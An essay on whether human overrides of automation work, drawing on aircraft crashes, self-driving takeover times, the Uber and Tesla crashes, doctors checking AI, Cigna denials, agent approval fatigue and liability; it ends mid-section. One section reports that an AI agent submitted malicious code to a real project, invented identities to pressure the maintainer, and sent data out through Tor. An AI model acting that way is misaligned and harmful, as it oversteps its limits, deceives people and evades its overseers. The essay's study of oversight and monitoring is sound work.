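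The first officer still wanted to land, so he pushed the column forward. The autopilot was set to climb, and it responded by moving the stabiliser nose-up, almost to its limit. The crew eventually disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. When the captain took over and tried to climb away, the engines were at high power and the nose rose to more than 50 degrees. The aircraft stalled and crashed, and 264 of the 271 people on board died.

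The pilots had the authority to land, and the autopilot had a working disconnect button. But in go-around mode, pushing the column didn't disconnect the autopilot, although a pilot could reasonably expect a hard push to override it. In 1993, Airbus had recommended a modification that would make a firm push disconnect the autopilot in this mode, but the airline hadn't yet installed it on this aircraft.

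An override therefore includes the rules about who wins such a contest. On the A300 the pilot had to press a separate button to win, and on the MAX Boeing had removed a protection that let the pilot stop the stabiliser by pulling. In both crashes, disconnecting the automation left its last setting in place. A designer could make that setting return to neutral when someone disconnects the automation, or at least show clearly how far it has moved. An automatic return could also be dangerous, because the sudden change might surprise a pilot who is already pushing or pulling hard.

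### How long drivers take

Pilots usually have some altitude to lose while they work out what is wrong, but a driver on a busy road may have only a few seconds. To measure takeover time, researchers let a simulated car drive itself, sound an alarm, and time how long the driver takes to steer, brake or switch off the automation.

In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers reacted faster when the situation was urgent, the alarm used sound or vibration, or they had already taken over in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a phone or tablet or looking away from the road.

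This figure is an average of averages, so it hides most of the variation between drivers. It may also be too low for real roads, where most drivers would not have just rehearsed an emergency. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, a literature review by Banks, Shaw and Large, reports that drivers of partly automated cars took between 1.2 and 15 seconds to respond to emergencies, and between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no urgency.

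The second range comes from a simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton with 26 drivers. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds when drivers were watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. The slowest response came from a driver who wasn't reading, so banning other activities wouldn't prevent every slow takeover.

A driver can take the wheel before regaining full control of the car. Banks and colleagues cite research in which drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over. They also report that most errors come in the first seconds after a takeover. Early experiments tested how much warning drivers needed to do as well as if they had been driving all along. In one that compared warnings of 4, 6 and 8 seconds, performance with 8 seconds did not differ significantly from manual driving. Another suggested that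 7 seconds was enough for a safe takeover.

### The ten-second rule and the slowest drivers

Conditional automation lets the driver stop watching the road but requires them to take over when asked. Under UN Regulation 157, which many countries in Europe and elsewhere apply to automated lane-keeping on motorways, the car must begin stopping if the driver doesn't respond to a request, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. The request must get stronger within the first four seconds. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer without waiting for the driver.

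Ten seconds is well above the pooled average of 2.7 seconds, but safety depends on how many drivers need more than ten. The table starts from Eriksson and Stanton's two medians and assumes that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, as in the earlier example of reactor crews. The spread is the takeover time of a driver one standard deviation slower than typical, divided by the median.

| Driver's activity | Median | Over 10 seconds, if the spread is 1.5 | Over 10 seconds, if the spread is 2 |
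|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 4.6 s | 3% | 13% |
| Reading | 6.1 s | 11% | 24% |

For drivers watching the road, the larger spread makes late takeovers more than four times as common but raises the average takeover time only from about 5.0 to 5.8 seconds, so the average would hardly show the change. These percentages are illustrative and probably too high for urgent requests, because the medians come from drivers who were under no time pressure. But if a million cars each issued one takeover request a month, even a 3% rate of late responses would mean 30,000 a month.

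Banks and colleagues criticise designs based on averages for this reason. They also think the common practice of designing for 90% of people leaves manufacturers knowing too little about the extremes. That practice leaves out one driver in ten, which is a lot when the result can be a crash. The slowest drivers may also be the ones who have fallen asleep or become ill, and a slightly longer warning won't help them.

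The UN rule deals with these drivers mainly by having the car stop itself if they miss the deadline. Stopping on a motorway is dangerous, but usually much less so than leaving the car moving with nobody in control. Partial automation, in which the driver must watch the road all the time, does not guarantee the driver any time to take over. It can fail without warning or never recognise an obstacle, so the driver's time to act begins only when the driver sees the danger.

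### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the car, a Volvo. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data, in a report that it adopted in November 2019:

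| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | Lidar, a laser sensor, also detected her, and the system classified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification changed several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | The system classified her as unknown again, partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
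| 1.2 s | The system classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, and a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 s | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow gently |
| 0.02 s | Vasquez took the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The system had detected Herzberg in time, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would continue across the road. Uber's designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crosswalk.

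Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay, which they called "action suppression," to prevent violent braking for false alarms. It left time for the system to check the hazard or for the operator to take over, but the car didn't warn Vasquez when the delay began. If emergency braking could not prevent a collision when the delay ended, the car was designed to sound an alarm and slow gently instead of braking as hard as possible.

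The delay probably made the impact much worse. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at about 43 mph. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared over that distance would have cut its speed to about 18 mph, or somewhat more allowing for the time the brakes take to engage. The impact might still have injured Herzberg badly, but a pedestrian is far more likely to survive being hit at 18 mph than at 39 mph.

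The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever the test system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the factory system on, varying the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the results suggest that its braking system was a better safeguard than the person Uber was relying on.

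Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the trip. She looked back at the road about one second before the impact, which was too late for nearly anyone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this conclusion: a driver at 44 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 57 metres to stop, and the car covered that distance in about 2.9 seconds. Vasquez's brake and steering wheel worked, and there was enough time for someone who was watching, so the override failed at the first condition, noticing the need to act.

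The company had made that failure more likely. In October 2017, five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It banned phone use and had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The problem was already known in the industry, since about five years earlier Google had seen its own employees stop watching the road in self-driving cars.

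The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

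Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was partly responsible, because she had a usable control and chose to look at her phone. But her employer, Uber, had made several decisions that left Herzberg's life depending on one person's attention, and nobody at the company faced a criminal charge for them. Uber later made changes that had been outside the operator's control. It removed the braking delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put two people back in each car and began monitoring them in real time.

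### Control returned less than a second before impact

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road all the time. In June 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

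If a car hands over control less than a second before impact, even a driver who reacts instantly can do little, and drivers in experiments take much longer than that on average to take over. At 60 mph, a car travels 27 metres in a second but needs about 51 metres to stop under hard braking. If Autopilot's last-second handover were the driver's only warning, the steering wheel and brakes would be only a nominal override.

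But the drivers often had an earlier chance. In the crashes where NHTSA had video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. The controls would have worked during those seconds, so the more important failure was again that drivers weren't watching or didn't realise that Autopilot wouldn't stop. Whether a carmaker should expect drivers to keep watching a system that usually works is a separate question from whether the brakes worked.

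The timing alone doesn't show that Autopilot switched itself off so that Tesla could say the driver was in control at impact, as some critics suspected. Driving software may disengage because it has finally detected something it can't handle, because emergency braking has started, or because the driver has grabbed the wheel, and all of these are likely in the last second before a crash. The figure is also an average, and it doesn't show why control ended in each case.

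Tesla's published safety statistics also count against that explanation, since they include any crash in which Autopilot was on within five seconds of the impact. NHTSA's crash-reporting rules use a 30-second window, so a last-second handover wouldn't keep a crash out of either count. It would be much better evidence of intent if Tesla repeatedly told courts or the public that Autopilot was off without mentioning that it had been driving a second earlier.

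## Does the person notice that an override is needed? Evidence from people checking AI

Errors in an AI system's output are often harder to notice than the emergency vehicle a Tesla driver could have seen by looking up, because a wrong diagnosis or a harmful command can look much like a correct one.

Approving or rejecting such output is an override, since a rejection changes what happens next. Usually the "reject" button works, and the reviewer has the authority and time to use it. Knowing when to press it is harder, because nothing flags a wrong answer. The reviewer can find one only by redoing part of the work the machine was meant to save, and most of the time this check finds no error. Noticing the need for an override is therefore usually the weakest of the five conditions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but they can be aware of it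 and still not know which output is wrong.

### An AI that got worse while doctors used it

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested directly whether people notice when an AI system malfunctions. They asked 48 people, whom they call physicians, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the system's help. They told participants only that the system was 96% accurate when its makers validated it. The researchers set its suggestions to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

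Half of the participants saw the suggestion before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could change it after seeing the suggestion. Having people answer first is a common remedy for automation bias, and Green mentions it.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where guessing would have given 50%. In the last block, people who had to answer before seeing the suggestion got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the suggestion first. The 95% confidence interval for that gap is roughly −2 to 27 points, so the trial is better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm.

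In the group that answered first, unaided accuracy showed no detectable decline across the four blocks, so lack of skill doesn't explain the result. Participants changed right answers to match a system that was wrong every time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

Schlicker and colleagues found that participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They suggest, tentatively, that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves. That would have been reasonable if the figure had still been true. Suppose that a doctor is right 80% of the time and that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's:

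| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 cases | AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 22 | 86% |
| 60% | 44 | 27% |
| 0% | 80 | 0% |

A doctor who forms a view before seeing the AI's answer can tell when they disagree, but not who is wrong. Deferring to the AI is sensible while it works but harmful once it fails, so the doctor has to notice when it starts failing. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, the expected number of disagreements in ten cases rises only from about two to four, which is easy to miss. A hospital that logged 1,000 cases would see disagreements rise from about 220 to 440. Recording the doctor's view first may therefore be more useful to someone monitoring the whole department than to the doctor. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction.

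The trial covered one narrow task, with no patient in the room and no other clinical information. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians. Adjusting for experience did not change the results, but 11 people are too few to show much about specialists. The AI also failed abruptly, going from good to useless within 40 recordings. Because the blocks always came in the same order, the effect of its decline is hard to separate from other effects of time. A real fault might be harder to spot because it affects only some patients, or a doctor might catch it sooner because the patient is visibly ill.

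An experiment with more experienced people also found a large effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
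|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of those mammograms right. All three groups did equally well when the AI was correct, so before the experiment a hospital might have judged them equally able to check it.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Participants in these experiments at least looked at each case. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial and did not open the files. A former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

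One Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours. One minute per claim would have taken about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, so Cigna would have needed many more doctors to do real reviews. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica the same thing and said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases.

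Cigna calls the reporting distorted. It says that PxDx only matches billing codes, without algorithms or AI, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims PxDx checks and says medical directors review the rest. The patient's doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code.

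If a simple rule really settles whether the plan covers a test, a doctor has little to add, and wrongly denying a cheap test does less harm than a wrong diagnosis. But the 94% figure covers claims that no doctor needed to see. It doesn't measure how carefully doctors looked at the other 6%, which are the ones where a patient could lose money. Appeals can't make up for a missing review, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. The speed of the denials shows that doctors could hardly have noticed an error, but nobody has published the share of these denials that were wrong.

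A judge has considered whether such a signature counts as a decision. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this promise. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge had to take the patients' allegations as true at that stage, but he accepted Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not handled three of the plaintiffs' claims. In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses, according to their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had set the trial for November 2027.

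### What an approval rate can show

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and give their users a similar stream of decisions. Claude Code, a programming agent, traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company blamed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

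The 97% alone can't establish that. If b is the share of requests that are bad, c the share of bad requests that the user rejects, and f the share of good requests that the user rejects, then

approval rate = 1 − [b × c + (1 − b) × f]

Very different situations produce the same figure:

| Invented case | Bad requests per 1,000 | Bad requests rejected | Good requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
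| Poor agent, careful user | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Poor agent, careless user | 30 | 4 | 26 | 97% |
| Good agent, careless user | 1 | 0 | 30 | 97% |

Safety depends on the catch rate, c, which is the chance that the person notices a bad request and acts on it. The approval rate only sets an upper limit on how many bad requests people stop. If they approve 97% of requests, they stop at most 30 bad ones per 1,000 requests.

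Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which shows that they don't approve everything automatically. But a user may reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted, so the figure doesn't show that people are better at finding dangers in plans than in commands.

Measuring how often people catch bad requests requires knowing which requests are bad. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The drop is consistent with fatigue, but part of it could be because testers who click fastest also get through the most requests.

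The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so developers may catch more dangerous commands when their own files are at risk. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing human approval with an automatic checker as the default, and people who use the checker leave the agent running for longer. Still, even if the true catch rate were three times the measured 13.6%, most dangerous commands would get through.

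Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that the checker allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the checker also caught, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed, which are the ones where a human reviewer would be most useful.

This doesn't justify removing the person everywhere. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the checker blocks an agent three times in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. By then, the user may have had little practice at judging the agent's requests.

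### How agents may weaken their supervisors

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument begins with users, who must judge whether each of an agent's steps is safe while also using it to get their own work done. The agent produces plans, explanations and commands faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts. For instance, experienced programmers may treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

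Over time, users also do less of the underlying work, look for evidence less often and become less familiar with the code they are supposed to review. Beginners may never acquire the skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add a feedback loop that Bainbridge's power plants didn't have. Developers often train AI systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, making later errors harder to notice.

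The evidence is stronger for fatigue within a session, which Anthropic's test supports, than for lasting loss of skill. On skill loss, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi rely partly on users' own accounts and early studies, and the two colonoscopy studies have conflicting results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present the feedback loop as a possibility and report no experiment that shows it happening. The heart-sound trial suggests that oversight can fail without skill loss, because participants followed a broken system even though their unaided accuracy did not decline.

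Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people documents to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The testers who got worse as their sessions went on give this view some support, but a few hours of use can't show what happens over several years.

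Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose changes for both the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. Developers could:

- have users record their own view before they see the agent's;
- ask at important moments what evidence would change the user's mind;
- let the agent do routine work within fixed limits, so that it asks for approval less often;
- group related changes so that the user can judge them together.

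Organisations could schedule breaks, move people between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it, and stop rewarding speed. At Cigna, not rewarding speed would have meant ending the monthly scorecards that showed how fast each doctor cleared cases.

The first measure on the developers' list failed in the heart-sound trial, but one trial with a binary choice doesn't rule it out for longer decisions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi don't expect any single measure to be enough. Limiting the number of requests looks more promising because the catch rate in Anthropic's test was lowest after many requests, but nobody has shown that fewer requests would restore it.

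They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output, as Anthropic did, and giving people who miss them a break or retraining. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the test instead of doing the job well. If the organisation also counts false rejections, planting errors is probably the paper's most valuable suggestion, because it can show whether the other measures work.

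### A reviewer who said no

People sometimes catch an AI system doing something harmful. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running hacking exercises with the models' usual safety filters off. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it, according to an AISI statement quoted by Pinsent Masons, a law firm.

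The maintainer met all five conditions. An outside contribution to such a project is a proposal, and the code does not change until a maintainer accepts it. The maintainer therefore had time, the authority to refuse, and a working control, and could refuse by doing nothing. A maintainer normally also knows the code well enough to judge a change, and this one noticed what was wrong.

The maintainer probably had an easier time noticing the problem than someone using an agent would. The proposal came from a stranger, and maintainers have good reason to distrust strangers. The maintainer also wasn't relying on the agent to finish a task and hadn't just approved 50 harmless requests from it. A company could copy part of this arrangement by having someone other than the agent's user review important changes, and by rejecting those changes unless the reviewer approves them.

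One refusal can't show how often maintainers would catch such code. The case is less biased than many success stories, though, because AISI found the submission by examining the agent's activity and would probably have found it even if the maintainer had accepted it. The maintainer also wasn't the only safeguard. A summary posted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier on Security, 2026) says the agent's unauthorised attempts failed because of a mix of human vigilance, the platforms' own defences and agents running out of their computing allowance.

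### How fast someone can stop an agent

AISI's own staff used a second override. On the morning of 28 July, their security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI, the team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious submission and stopped all related evaluations. They knew where to look because of an automatic alarm, which made their task much easier than spotting one bad step among thousands. But the agent had already submitted the code, and stopping the agent could not withdraw it.

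Suppose a developer could halt an agent within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That figure would measure only the last of the five conditions, whether the control takes effect, because it is timed from the order. The halt time would make no difference if nobody noticed the problem. If staff took ten minutes to notice it and decide to act, the agent would run for 10 minutes and 35 seconds after the problem began, and an instant halt would shorten that by less than 6%.

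The 35 seconds would matter more if an automatic monitor ordered the halt, because the control would then account for most of the delay. If a person has to order it, the developer could measure the rest of the delay by planting a harmful-looking action in a contained test, without warning the staff on duty, and timing how long they take to order the halt.

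## Does blaming the operator make the system safer?

A driver who looks up a second too late, or a reviewer who approves one dangerous command among fifty harmless ones, had a working control and didn't use it. Blaming that person may still do some good if it makes the next operator more careful. But if people blame whoever held the control, regardless of what that person could have done, operators have less reason to take care and more reason to avoid the control.

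### How people assign blame

People like to have a manual control, and its presence makes them blame the owner more. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found both effects in a series of online experiments, reported in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*. In one of them, which Dinerstein (2024) describes in *The Illusion of Control*, 97 Americans chose between two self-driving cars. The only differences were that one had a manual mode and cost 10% more. Both cars drove better than a person and arrived sooner, but most participants still wanted the manual mode.

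Another 136 people, in Norway, read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic in 2035 and badly hurt two drivers. Half read that the car had no manual mode, and the rest read that it had one but the owner had let the car drive. The second group condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable, though participants still thought the manufacturer was more liable than the owner. The results were similar for a robot surgeon that cut an artery, an AI that missed a tumour on an X-ray and a program that lost a widow's savings on one share.

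Some of this extra blame makes sense, because an owner with a manual mode had a choice. But the story described the car as safer than a human driver, so letting it drive was the safer choice. In another experiment with 454 Americans, a manual mode made readers more likely to think the human had caused the accident and could have prevented it. Arnestad and colleagues conclude that people assign this extra responsibility even when the human has no time or ability to take over.

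Another online experiment tested whether people consider a driver's ability to avoid a crash when they assign blame. Each of 250 people read one of five stories in which a partly automated car suddenly asked its driver to take over, the driver failed and the car crashed. The driver had been attentive, or had been distracted for seconds or minutes by either the car's entertainment system or a wandering mind. Readers rated the distracted drivers' awareness about 31 points lower on a 100-point scale and recognized that less aware drivers were less able to avoid the crash. Yet they blamed the distracted drivers about 10 points more than the attentive one. A driver's lower ability had no detectable effect on blame, and readers shifted none of the blame to the car or its maker.

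Many of these readers reasoned that the driver had agreed to supervise the car. People blame drunk drivers on the same grounds, and the argument fits a driver who chose to use the entertainment system. It fits less well when a driver's mind wandered, because nobody decides to daydream and a long uneventful drive makes it likely. But readers blamed both drivers about equally. Many may not have known how automation affects attention, since the researchers had not told them and 201 of the 250 had rarely or never driven such a car. The duty to supervise probably also explains why these readers mostly blamed the driver, while Arnestad's participants, whose machines needed no supervision, mostly blamed the maker.

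A human's presence can also reduce the blame a machine gets for the same mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues describe cars that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup, either of which could be a person or a machine. When only one driver had erred, readers blamed that driver, human or not. They rated the blame on the car or its maker at 75.6 out of 100 when a fully automated car erred alone, but at 59.5 when a human backup also failed to step in.

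When both had erred, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine in the first two studies, but less than 3 points more in the largest, which had 2,000 participants. The evidence that people blame the human more is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much more. Awad and colleagues worry that if juries set the standards for such cars, makers will face too little pressure to fix them.

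People may accept this extra responsibility for themselves. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a two-member team at a bank made a harmful mistake and nothing showed which member was at fault. Participants rated a human member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. They did so even when they imagined being that human. They saw the AI as less free to decide, which seems to explain at least part of the effect.

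All of these studies collected quick judgments about short written cases. Nobody was actually hurt, and participants heard no lawyers or expert witnesses. The results fit Elish's account of the moral crumple zone, but they measure what people think after an accident. They don't show whether expecting to be blamed changes how anyone drives or checks an AI's work.

### What blame can and can't change

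The argument for blaming the operator is that people who will have to answer for the result have a reason to put the phone away, keep in practice and read the file before signing. They also have a reason to press for better equipment, because they could lose their jobs over a late alarm or a confusing screen. This works best when the people responsible also have power. An airline captain, for instance, answers for the flight and can refuse to take off.

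But liability can't make operators take care that is beyond their power. Of the five conditions for a working override, noticing the failure and having the skill to respond depend partly on the operator's effort. Other people mostly decide how much time the operator has, what authority the operator has and whether the control works. Suppose fear of blame raises the chance of noticing a failure from 0.6 to 0.9 and the chance of having the skill from 0.8 to 0.9. The operator always has the authority to act and the control always works, but the alarm leaves enough time in only one failure in ten.

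| | Usual care | Extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Late alarm, enough time in 10% of failures | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Early alarm, enough time in 80% of failures | 0.38 | 0.65 |

The figures in the table are rescue probabilities. With the late alarm, the extra care saves about 3 more cases in every 100 failures. An earlier alarm without the extra care saves about 34 more. Adding the extra care to the earlier alarm saves another 26, so blame helps most where the override is already usable.

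Even the parts of the job that depend on effort have limits, because people can't watch a quiet display for long, however motivated they are. The Tesla drivers who hit emergency vehicles were risking their own lives, already a strong motive to watch the road. Those crashes are a biased sample, since drivers who stayed alert out of fear mostly didn't crash. Still, the prospect of a lawsuit seems unlikely to have made the drivers who weren't looking watch the road.

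Blame can also keep designers from getting information they need. Just as pilots may avoid flying by hand because they fear the recorded data, an operator who expects punishment may not report a near miss, so the employer doesn't learn that the alarm comes too late.

### When a redesign is worth building but nobody builds it

If the operator can't fix the machine, someone else needs a reason to. Suppose that a redesign would cost a carmaker $40 million and prevent $100 million in expected harm. Society as a whole would gain $60 million. If courts make the maker bear 30% of the harm and drivers the rest, the redesign saves the maker only $30 million, so a maker that looks only at its own costs doesn't build it. If the maker bears all of the harm, it saves $100 million and builds it. In general, it builds when

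s × H > C

where s is the share of the harm that it bears, H the harm prevented and C the cost. Here the share has to exceed 40%.

The drivers bear the other $70 million but can't redesign the car. The best argument for leaving liability with them is that they could pay more for a safer car, and the maker would break even if buyers together offered an extra $10 million. But buyers would have to know about the risk and recognise the safer design. Arnestad's participants were willing to pay extra for a manual mode in a car that drove better without one, which suggests that some buyers pay for a feeling of control. The argument also doesn't apply to employees such as Uber's test driver, who don't choose the car.

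Courts don't have to divide the harm in fixed shares. If a maker had to pay for all of the harm whenever it skipped a redesign that was worth its cost, it would build the $40 million redesign to avoid paying $100 million. In practice, many victims never sue. If only a third of the harm led to a payment, even a maker liable for everything would expect to pay about $33 million, which is less than the redesign costs, so it would again not build.

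Liability could also help customers tell whether a human backup works. Bauer (2026), a compliance consultant, models this in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. In an invented example, an AI gets 10% of jobs wrong. One supplier's staff catch 90% of the errors and another's catch 20%, so 1 job in 100 fails with the first and 8 in 100 with the second. Customers can't see the difference in advance, and each failure costs them $1,000. If they can prove only half of the failures, a supplier has to promise $2,000 for each proven one to cover customers' losses. That promise costs the good supplier $10 a job on average and the poor one $80, so the good supplier can offer it at a price the other can't match.

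The promise is worthless if the supplier can't pay, and courts may refuse to enforce a payment well above the actual loss. Bauer knows of no court that has yet accepted maintaining a human backup as a reason to allow such a payment. But the idea puts the cost on the organisation that hires, trains and equips the reviewers, and that organisation can improve all five conditions.

### The Florida verdict on Autopilot

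On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The SUV's occupants, 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

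In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026). It was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot. McGee had already settled with the victims' side. Tesla argued that he deserved all of the blame, but Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit was still pending in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, filed a brief supporting Tesla.

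McGee could have prevented the crash by watching the road, so he had a usable override. The victims' side argued that Tesla could have prevented it too, in three ways:

- by blocking Autopilot on roads like this one;
- by using a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- by making the car brake for obstacles outside its lane.

None of these was in McGee's power. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the court also mentioned a 2016 Tesla film, later revealed to be staged. It said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", which comes close to saying that the driver had no practical function, though Tesla presumably meant to praise the car.

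A 33% share would be too small to justify the redesign in the example above, which needed more than 40%, but the punitive damages raise Tesla's share above that threshold. If $42.6 million is a third of the compensation for the whole harm, the harm is about $129 million, and Tesla would pay nearly twice that in total. However, one verdict is weak evidence of what share of the harm the company bears on average.

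The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that such verdicts will make cars less safe. It points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator and that the missing features were not standard in 2019. It also warns that a car that brakes for objects beside the road may stop for no reason and be hit from behind. More broadly, it argues that a company that adds one safety feature will face lawsuits for not adding more, and so may not add any.

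This argument has some merit. Suppose a driver-assistance system cuts crashes from 150 to 50. Drivers paid for the original 150. If the maker has to pay for the remaining 50, its legal costs rise even though it has prevented 100 crashes, and it gains only if buyers pay more for the safer car. But the argument depends on the system preventing crashes and on the missing features being costly or risky. A camera that watches the driver, or a limit on where Autopilot works, wouldn't cause needless braking.

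Some Florida politicians share the Chamber's concern. A state bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026, Electrek reported, but its sponsor can bring it back. The EU is making it easier to sue manufacturers. Its member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules, which let courts presume a product was defective if its complexity makes a defect too hard to prove. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025.

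### The UK's protection for the person in the driving seat

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles much of this in advance. When a car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence through the way the car drives. Responsibility for the driving passes to a company, which must be named for every authorised vehicle, according to the law firm SHMA.

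The protection has conditions:

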